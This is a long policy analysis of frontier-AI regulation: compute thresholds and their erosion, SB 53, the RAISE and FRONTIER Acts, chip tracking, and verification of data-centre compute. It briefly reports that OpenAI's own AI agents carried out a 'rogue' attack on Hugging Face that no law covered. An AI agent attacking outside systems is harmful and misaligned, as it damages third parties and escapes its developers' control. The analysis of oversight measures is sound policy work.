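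According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, once a standard chip for training AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered training compute the best available way to decide which models deserved scrutiny. A developer can calculate it with little effort and estimate it before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists. Developers can't easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because that would normally give them a weaker model. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

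They also called compute "an imperfect proxy for risk". They wanted governments to use the threshold only to choose which models to look at, and to use tests of those models to decide what safeguards the developer needs.

### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years. The rough costs below assume that a modern chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and always rents for $2 an hour.

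| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $24 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $660,000 |

After about 15 months, the compute needed for the ability drops below the EU's threshold as well as the American one. To keep up, a government would have to cut its threshold sixfold every year, and within two or three years the rule would cover the small developers it was supposed to spare. However, the table shows what an efficient developer could do. Companies keep many of their best techniques secret, so others may take longer to catch up.

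The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a historical estimate in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the same ability would still need about 3.5 × 10^25 operations after two years, and would take more than four years to fall below the EU's threshold. Legislators could probably keep up with that pace, but would struggle with a sixfold annual improvement.

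California's procedure for updating its threshold is slow. The state's Department of Technology reviews SB 53 annually, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can change the definitions, because legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general do it. If a recommendation took 18 months to become law, efficiency would have improved about fifteenfold in the meantime. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold.

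Lowering a threshold also increases the number of models it covers, which is already growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that in April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and two exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold and 45 to 148 above the American one by the end of 2028. A regulator able to examine ten models a year would soon have a long queue, including many models that no longer seemed remarkable.

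Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would catch 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, while the compute required for any particular dangerous ability fell.

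Changes in training methods cause a further problem that regular updates would not solve. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of the compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that stage, since later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step. An article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the original compute. Together with more time spent on each answer, it raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%.

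A simple total of compute counts operations in every stage equally, so it underrates a model trained this way. It can also omit compute the developer used on other models, as in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the large one's ability using 3% of the compute. The rules typically count only the small model's training. The loophole is smaller where the law also covers the large model, even if the company never sells it.

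### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kumar and Manning relied on such estimates, so their forecast for 10^26 may be too high as well.

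Most 2026 Claude models would therefore fall outside the model-specific duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under these laws, because its largest models may have used more compute.

According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June and expected the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden its rivals. But at a sixfold annual improvement, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

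McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack unregulated. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports only that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which could mean the compute figure or the requirement that someone be hurt. If McCandlish is right, removing the injury requirement would not have been enough to cover the attack. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute figure, so it might not have covered the attack either.

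Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers use compute for much more than the final training of a model. They also run thousands of experiments, generate training data and serve customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the rental price assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate.

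Research compute may also explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, 80% of which METR attributed to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to under half. In one model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are uncertain, but if the argument is roughly right, a government worried about automated AI research should watch a company's total research compute more closely than the size of any one model.

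### When monitoring is worth having

Monitoring compute is worth funding if the danger from AI grows with the amount of compute used, if few organisations have enough chips to build dangerous AI, and if a government may need to limit AI development or check that others have done so. People who reject any of these assumptions have less reason to fund it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three to some degree. They argue in their 2025 essay that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that keeping any restriction effective would take increasingly draconian measures. The falling costs in the table above support their argument. A government might be able to monitor everyone who can spend $140 million on a training run, but it could not monitor everyone who can spend $660,000 without inspecting a large part of the ordinary economy.

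Their argument is weaker for new abilities, because spending at the frontier is rising even as each existing ability gets cheaper. One of the few companies that can spend billions of dollars a quarter is likely to reach any new ability first. A government can watch those companies, but it will lose track of the many others that reach the same ability later. If the cost of an ability falls sixfold each year, it drops from $140 million to $1 million in under three years. Monitoring therefore gives a government some time to prepare for each new danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would want it to spend that time on resilience, which they would probably say it should be doing anyway.

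Anthropic's disclosure reopened the question of whether only a few organisations have enough chips. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors can find every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. A secret project would then still need about 10^26 operations to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, and continued efficiency gains would lower the figure further, so an agreement would have to cover smaller data centres each year.

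### Duties triggered by training compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly reply that they never meant compute to measure danger. If crossing the threshold only requires a company to notify the government and test its model, including a harmless model adds little burden. But this reply doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a regulator won't order tests of models it doesn't know about.

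Governments could instead decide which companies to cover and then include all their advanced models. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly because this would avoid arguments about which operations to count. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Dropping the compute condition for companies that develop general-purpose models would close much of the gap that compute thresholds leave.

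In the fast scenario, a laboratory with a vast supply of chips might sell nothing and keep its best models for its own research. A rule based on revenue could miss it entirely, but one based on annual spending on AI compute would cover it. With a limit of $1 billion, the spending rule would have exempted Anthropic in 2023 but would cover it today, when its spending is many times that amount.

Another possible trigger is training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed using it to help set limits on development. A model that reached a given loss with less compute would still trigger the rule, so efficiency gains would not weaken it.

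| Trigger | Main advantage | Who might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Developers know it in advance | Efficient developers of capable models |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The number of models stays manageable | Efficient developers, increasingly |
| Training loss | Efficiency gains don't weaken it | Models that owe their abilities to later training |
| Company revenue | Accountants already check it | Laboratories with nothing on sale |
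| Spending on AI compute | It covers research as well as finished models | Small groups that adapt open models |

In the gradual scenario, a duty to notify the government costs companies very little, although the accompanying tests and reports cost more. Officials might have years to adjust a bad threshold. In the fast scenario, the government learns from the notifications which companies to watch, but AI that improves its own training methods would make a fixed compute threshold obsolete sooner. If training efficiency improved twelvefold a year instead of sixfold, then within a year a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold.

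A duty only to notify leaves little room for abuse. The risk grows if officials can freely change a threshold that triggers heavier duties, since they could choose a figure that catches a company they dislike. Requiring them to publish their reasons and apply any change to every company would make this harder. Notification is a low-regret measure if it covers companies by spending as well as by compute. If it relies on a fixed compute threshold alone, it imposes little burden but may soon miss the models that matter.

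### Customer checks by cloud providers

Some proposals would require cloud providers to find out who their customers are, as banks must. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, a version of SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sought penalties from operators without these procedures.

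These checks would be most useful for finding customers nobody had noticed, such as a front company renting American chips for a foreign laboratory. They would reveal little about the best-known developers, whose large contracts are already public. But a customer that wanted to stay hidden could split its work among several providers so that none of them saw the whole project. Catching it would require the providers to pool their records, which is more intrusive than having each check its own customers.

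Falling costs particularly weaken monitoring by cloud providers. A customer renting $140 million of computing power is unusual enough to justify questions, but one renting $4 million could be a drug company or a film studio. Some providers also develop AI themselves, so detailed questions about a customer's training plans could give them useful information about a competitor.

In the gradual scenario, checks on the largest customers might help to enforce sanctions, while adding modest paperwork and slightly reducing privacy. In the fast scenario, they could expose a hidden project if someone followed up the report within weeks. An abusive government could use the records to learn what its critics were working on, or press a provider to cut them off. If it later repealed the rule, it would still have the information it had collected. Checks are therefore low-regret only if they are limited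 to very large customers and collect little beyond who those customers are and how much they rent. Leaving the records with the provider until an official shows a reason to see them would limit the harm further.

### Tracking chips

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. In November 2026, Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. The act would allow several methods, including inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

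The time a chip takes to reply to a message can show roughly where it is, because nothing travels faster than light. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives a signed reply ten milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away, since light covers about 3,000 km in that time. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less because the network may be congested, and a chip that never connects to the internet won't reply.

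The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips. Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, so this evidence is useful but one-sided.

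The bill's details could also make tracking ineffective. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the point. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a tracking method. If it became law in December 2026, tracking might not begin until the end of 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

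Tracking is low-regret only for people who already want export controls. It gives them a fairly cheap way to enforce the controls in either scenario, but people who think the controls do more harm than good will see little benefit in enforcing them better. Foreign buyers may also worry that the US government could one day switch off a chip that reports its location, and some might turn to Chinese suppliers.

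The Chip Security Act would reveal very little about the developers most likely to automate AI research first, because it applies to exported chips and those developers are mainly American. A register of large data centres inside the United States would reveal more. Biden's executive order included a similar duty to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. A register is also closer to a no-regret measure than tracking exported chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and electricity companies could use the register to plan the grid even if AI progress stalled.

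### Verifying what a data centre is running

A government can know where chips are without knowing whether they are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job, recording how many hours of chip time it used, who ran it, what kind of work it was and which model it involved. The company would publish the totals, and auditors would check the log, for example by comparing it with the site's electricity use or rerunning a sample of jobs to see whether the results matched.

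Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic audit. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had moved a third of its chips from research to serving customers, but not to rule out a single hidden project. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it comes to about $2.4 billion a year at Anthropic's current rate of spending, enough for about 17 training runs of 10^26 operations.

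Companies can begin reporting their compute without any agreement on limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute and states that the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Rival countries would need stronger proof than rival companies, because a Chinese inspector would not trust an American auditor. Neither government would want the other's inspectors to learn how its best models work. IFP's package therefore gives much attention to verification technology that reveals only how chips are used.

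IFP and the employees who asked for this research present it as preparation that commits nobody to limiting AI. That is formally correct, because a government can pay for prototypes and never install them. But working tools would make limits easier to adopt, which Narayanan and Kapoor might count as a drawback. Someone who expects governments to misuse such limits could oppose even the research for the same reason.

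The research itself is cheap enough to be worth funding even if governments are unlikely to need it. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing working tools. If those tools would be worth $10 billion to a government that needed to verify a limit, the programme is worth funding when the chance of that need is above 5%. Erdil puts the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI research at 10–20%, which would probably justify the programme if about half of such accelerations led governments to seek verifiable limits. Someone who thinks those limits would backfire should value the tools at zero or less.

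Installing the equipment in every large data centre is a much bigger step. In the gradual scenario, companies would bear the cost and the security risks for years with little benefit. An abusive government could use detailed logs to learn its critics' research plans or to steal trade secrets. In the fast scenario, the same equipment might let two rivals slow down without having to trust each other. Research takes years, so a government that waits until it needs the equipment may not have it in time. A government could fund the research and voluntary trials now and decide separately on compulsory installation.

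## Costs shared by the whole package

A planner who tests measures one at a time can miss costs of the whole package. Passing even a mild law takes political effort that could have gone to a stronger one, and Congress may later override mild state laws as part of a federal deal. Definitions stay in statutes after the technology changes. Duties from several governments overlap, and voters may come to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. Climate policy has a longer record with no-regret measures, and researchers have since checked some of them.

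### Two warnings from climate policy

Home insulation is a typical no-regret climate measure, because lower heating bills should repay the cost whatever happens to the climate. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested this claim in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018), a study of the Weatherization Assistance Program, through which the US government insulates low-income families' homes for free. From a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households, they randomly chose some to encourage and help to apply, then compared energy use between those households and the rest.

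The work cost about twice as much as it saved in energy, so the programme failed the IPCC's strict standard. Engineering models had projected more than three times the savings that households achieved. The economists found no evidence that families had used the cheaper heat to keep their homes significantly warmer. The average return was about −7.8% a year, even when they counted the benefits of lower emissions.

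The result is a warning about any AI measure justified by projected savings that nobody has checked, although one programme in one state can't show that energy efficiency never pays. The hypothetical testing centre spends $60 million a year checking AI products and is expected to save public bodies $75 million. If the real savings were only a third of that, or $25 million, the centre would lose $35 million a year on that work. A government could measure the real savings by choosing at random which purchases the centre examines and comparing them with the rest.

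The Michigan study is less relevant to a duty to report a loss of control. Supporters of that duty claim only that it is cheap and could matter enormously in a bad year, not that it pays for itself in ordinary ones. If they are too optimistic, the mistake will be harder to detect, because an AI catastrophe may happen once or never, whereas gas bills arrive every month.

In *The dynamics of vulnerability* (2015), Lisa Dilling and colleagues questioned another no-regret claim. Some reports had suggested that communities could prepare for climate change by coping better with the droughts and floods they already had. Dilling and colleagues argued that this helps with present weather but doesn't prepare people for a different climate. It can even leave them more exposed, by making a community less flexible or by moving the danger elsewhere. A levee, for example, keeps out ordinary floods, so people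 build houses behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it does more damage than it would have done before the levee was built.

Something similar could happen with AI if a safeguard encourages people to depend on a product. A hospital might rely more heavily on a model because it passed a government test, then suffer more when a later version fails in a way the test didn't cover. The comparison is much weaker for technical staff, because a government can quickly move its evaluators to a new problem, while a levee can't be moved to another river. Legal definitions are in between, since legislatures can change them but often don't.

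### Political effort

Winter and Bullock urge advocates of stricter rules to support their package "even as you continue to advocate for more ambitious proposals". This assumes that advocates have the resources to do both, which is doubtful if opponents fight mild rules as hard as strict ones.

The RAISE Act is mostly a disclosure law, yet its sponsor in the New York Assembly, Alex Bores, became the first target of Leading the Future, a political group that technology investors and executives launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Brundage counts the rise of such groups among the reasons 2025 was a lost year for AI policy. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes profile of a "$150 million AI lobbying war" over state laws. That figure covers both sides, including groups with safety-minded donors that support state laws because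 they expect those laws to pass faster than federal ones. The same sum would fund CAISI at its current budget for about 14 years.

Campaigning for a mild law can use up money and volunteers needed to pass a stronger one, which a comparison between the mild law and doing nothing leaves out. Suppose a coalition has enough money and volunteers for one campaign. A disclosure law would bring benefits of $5 billion and has an 80% chance of passing, so campaigning for it is worth $4 billion on average. A law requiring strong outside audits would bring $60 billion. The coalition should campaign for audits if it thinks they have more than about a 7% chance of passing, even if the disclosure law is much more likely to pass.

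CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed. This gives some support to the cautious choice, because campaigning for a bill that can't pass achieves little. However, nobody knows how those bills would have done with the effort that went into milder ones.

A mild law can also affect the chances of passing a stricter one. California enacted SB 53 after a more ambitious bill was vetoed, and within a year of the signing, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. SB 53 gave reformers something to amend, but OpenAI made its request after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack probably changed more minds than the law did.

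Winter and Bullock's willingness to use almost unlimited political capital doesn't solve the problem, because Congress can't add time for debates and votes the way a government can borrow money. Their argument that a 5% chance of helping would justify the effort also applies to stricter measures. It shows that many policies are worth trying but doesn't help choose among them when they compete for the same votes.

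### Trading state laws for a federal one

Supporters of preemption want one national rule in place of many state ones. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the White House's view that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and that states should not regulate it. Winter and Bullock agree that frontier AI should eventually be mainly a federal responsibility, but they object to overriding state laws before Congress has decided what will replace them.

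Congress has considered very different bargains:

| Proposal | State rules it would block | Duration | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Nearly all AI regulation | Ten years, later cut to five | Nothing |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on AI development | Three years | Federal duties for frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | No end date | Federal duties, audits and emergency orders |

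The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the next proposal in the table (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It offered more in return, but its wording was still broad. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, which has little to do with catastrophes.

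LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, advised Congress against passing the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved in that direction. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's organisation, welcomed its narrower preemption and its auditing rules. Criticism therefore improved the terms, except that the new bill would permanently block the state laws it covers.

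The July text, which the office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers much in exchange. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would address much of Brundage's complaint that SB 53 lets companies publish garbage. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

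States would also keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over their own purchases. Winter and Bullock consider creating federal transparency rules and overriding the state versions in one bill a fair and historically normal exchange. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act is a much better deal than the moratorium.

But the act would impose duties only on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, while its ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company built a dangerous model with less compute, the act would require nothing of it, and no state could make it disclose, audit or report the danger. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that this gap could matter soon.

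States might also have to stop enforcing their framework rules months before the federal one began. Large developers would have a year after the act became law to publish a federal framework, but the section on state laws has no starting date of its own. California could argue that its obligations survive because the section blocks only "new substantive obligations" and its own are not new. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which leaves little doubt about the intention.

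The act would also limit future federal choices. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make other powers harder to misuse for that purpose, but a government that needed a different tool would have to get Congress to pass another law.

These details may change. On 19 November, Trahan announced a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The November elections may also have changed what each side can demand. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

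A federal law that overrides a mild state law has to be worth more than that law if the state might later have passed a stricter one. To estimate roughly how much more, suppose the mild law is worth $10 million a year, and there is a 20% chance that the state will later replace it with a strict one worth $60 million a year. Leaving the state free to act is then worth an average of $20 million a year (80% of $10 million plus 20% of $60 million). A permanent federal law that nobody expects Congress to strengthen would have to be worth at least that much, which is twice the value of the mild law. An expiry date would lower this threshold, because the states would get their powers back.

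### Definitions that outlast the technology

As written, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them. It would also require them to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. Officials could therefore find that the compute threshold had become too high but be unable to lower it.

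SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added this threshold to reassure startups that the bill would cover only very large businesses. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed SB 1047, the legislature would have needed a new bill to cover such models.

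Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power and suggest limiting how much the legislature delegates. The agency also needs authority over the right part of the definition. The EU lets its AI Office decide much of what counts as a model with systemic risk, but the AI Act itself fixes the focus on models instead of companies. The office therefore has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which it calls "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications".

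The EU has also shown that a legislature can quickly revise a law it has passed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

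This is evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, but the change only gave companies more time. Tightening a rule that quickly might be harder, because the companies that would pay for the change have more reason to lobby than the many people who would each benefit a little. The late decision also penalised companies that had prepared for the original date and rewarded those that had waited. In the fast scenario, AI research might be largely automated within about two years of the new dates, leaving little time to learn from the rules and improve them.

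### Overlapping duties and the price of compliance

Rules can accumulate quickly when several governments act at once. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that within a few weeks in 2026, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, the White House issued an executive order on AI security, and Trahan and Obernolte released their draft. Each measure might be cheap by itself, but a developer that operates everywhere has to check the same incident against several definitions and deadlines. This is easier for a company with a large legal department than for a smaller competitor.

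Published estimates of compliance costs vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Meeting the AI Act's requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000 per system |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | The proposed AI Act's effect on the whole European economy | €31 billion over five years |
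| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | A small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |
| Winter and Bullock, 2026 | The abandoned US rule on reporting safety tests | About five companies sending an email every few months |

The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, and the Commission was defending its own proposal. Much of the difference between their figures for a single company depends on whether it already has a quality management system or must build one. Both estimates predate the final law, so neither measures what companies have paid.

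Winter and Bullock's figure is low because it counts the work of sending a report but not the tests the report describes. Leaving out the tests is reasonable for a simple reporting rule, since developers already run many of them. It would be misleading for the FRONTIER Act, under which the largest developers would receive an outside assessment at least every six months and have 14 days to explain how they would correct any problems. Within 30 days, they would also have to send the government a further report and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

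The bill's sponsors say it protects small companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin says it focuses on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The thresholds support this claim, since a developer counts as large only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million.

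The disadvantage therefore falls mainly on companies just above a threshold. Suppose a large developer's duties cost $5 million a year. That would be 1.5% of the annual AI spending of a company that had just qualified. For Anthropic, which spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, it would be about 0.01%. Both companies could afford it, but the smaller one would have a reason to delay growing past the threshold or to sell itself to a larger rival.

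A uniform federal law would remove some of this duplication. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents that as a central purpose of the FRONTIER Act, and CSIS makes the same case for a federal framework. But reducing overlap this way tends to worsen the drawbacks of preemption. Governments could take the less drastic step of accepting each other's forms. A company could then file one report by the earliest deadline, and each state could still ask for more.

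### The impression that the problem is handled

Brundage believes real regulation of frontier AI is much closer to zero than most people realise. If he is right, a law with "safety" or "transparency" in its title might reduce the pressure for stronger rules without reducing the danger much.

Experiments on climate policy show how this can happen. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people about a carbon tax, and also offered some of them a much milder policy that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, people offered the milder policy were less likely to support the tax. The researchers suggest that it gave them false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. The effect disappeared when people also learned how little the milder policy would achieve, and they still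 supported that policy.

The effect could be smaller for AI policy. A carbon tax charges voters directly, so they have a reason to want an excuse to avoid it, while strict rules for frontier developers would mostly burden a few companies that many voters already distrust. Visible failures can also correct a false impression, as when Californians learned that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. In the fast scenario, though, the first failure the public notices might be serious.

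The experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is for politicians who pass a disclosure law to explain what it doesn't do. Clark did this for his own proposals when he wrote that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived very soon. The label "no-regret" makes such limits easier to miss, because it refers only to a measure's low cost and not to how much the measure achieves.

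### Whether the stakes outweigh the costs

Winter and Bullock mainly reply that their measures would cost companies very little and that taxpayers would bear most of the expense, which is trivial compared with the possible effects of transformative AI. Large developers would also pay some of it, since the FRONTIER Act would charge them fees to cover the cost of their registration. The sums are small either way, so the reply is convincing as far as financial costs are concerned.

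They also concede that most of the package would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. In that case, the shared costs could make the package a net loss even if every measure had passed its own test. Suppose five measures each bring a net gain of $20 million in the gradual scenario, for a total of $100 million. If overlapping duties and wasted legislative effort cost $150 million, the package loses $50 million. It would then be low-regret instead of no-regret, and a government would have to assign some probability to the fast scenario to justify it. If the package gained $2 billion in that scenario, a probability of about 2.4% would be enough.

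Some shared harms, however, grow with the stakes just as the benefits do, so high stakes don't make them trivial. If a federal bargain prevents a state from passing a stronger law, or a mild law uses up the support that a stronger one needed, most of the harm comes in the fast scenario. If the bargain in this example also gave up a 10% chance of a state law worth $30 billion in the fast scenario, the expected loss there would be $3 billion, more than the whole package gained.

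IFP replies that doing nothing is also politically risky. If AI causes serious harm and officials are unprepared, the public will demand action, and officials could respond with a badly designed or draconian rule. IFP's example is a ban on new data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also deprive people of computing power for solving other problems. This is a good argument for writing plans and hiring experts before a crisis, but a weaker one for passing a mild law early, because a law that doesn't cover the first serious incident could make the public angrier and the response harsher.

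## Whether the package is enough if transformative AI is near

In March 2025, Clark wrote that his own no-regret list would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He had begun to think these dates might be right, but he worried about basing policy on them. The stronger measures he could think of would help if powerful AI arrived that soon but do harm if it didn't.

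Besides strict security and compulsory testing, Clark considered publicising particular misuses of AI, or even demonstrating them. This might persuade politicians to act, but they would be less likely to believe the next warning if the attacks never came. It might also give attackers ideas. Clark did not resolve the dilemma and called for a wider discussion.

Within sixteen months, the US government had taken some strong measures anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government had no testing law when it did this, and its testing agency was small and unstable. If AI looks dangerous enough, governments may take strong measures whether or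 not they have prepared, so a planner should also ask whether the package would help them act more competently.

### Lead times

Many of the package's measures have not started yet. The table lists their dates beside forecasts of AI progress. The time horizons assume that METR's latest trend continues.

| Date | Policy | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Time horizon of about 35 hours |
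| During 2027 | Chip tracking might begin at the end of the year, if Congress passes the Chip Security Act now | Superhuman AI researcher, according to the AI Futures Project |
| January 2028 | Illinois's annual audits begin this year | Time horizon of about 350 hours |
| Late 2028 | A testing agency founded today might have two years' experience | Full automation of AI research by 2028, according to leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic |
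| January 2029 | California must have its register of AI auditors | Time horizon of about 3,600 hours |
| 2032 | | More than 99% of AI research tasks automated, according to a simple METR model |

IFP reports both the company leaders' estimates and the METR model. Anthropic has also written that it expects transformative AI by 2028. AI companies know their internal models better than anyone else, but they gain when investors believe success is close. METR has no such interest, and its date is four years later. Even so, an agency that takes two years to become useful would have to start soon to be ready for either date.

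The time horizons come from a short calculation. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. From 20 November 2026 to 1 January 2028 is about 13.4 months, so the horizon would then be:

27 × 2^(13.4 / 3.6) ≈ 27 × 13.2 ≈ 356 hours

This is roughly two months of full-time work for one person. In March 2025, METR thought models would very probably complete month-long tasks by 2030. If the current trend continues, they will do so around September 2027.

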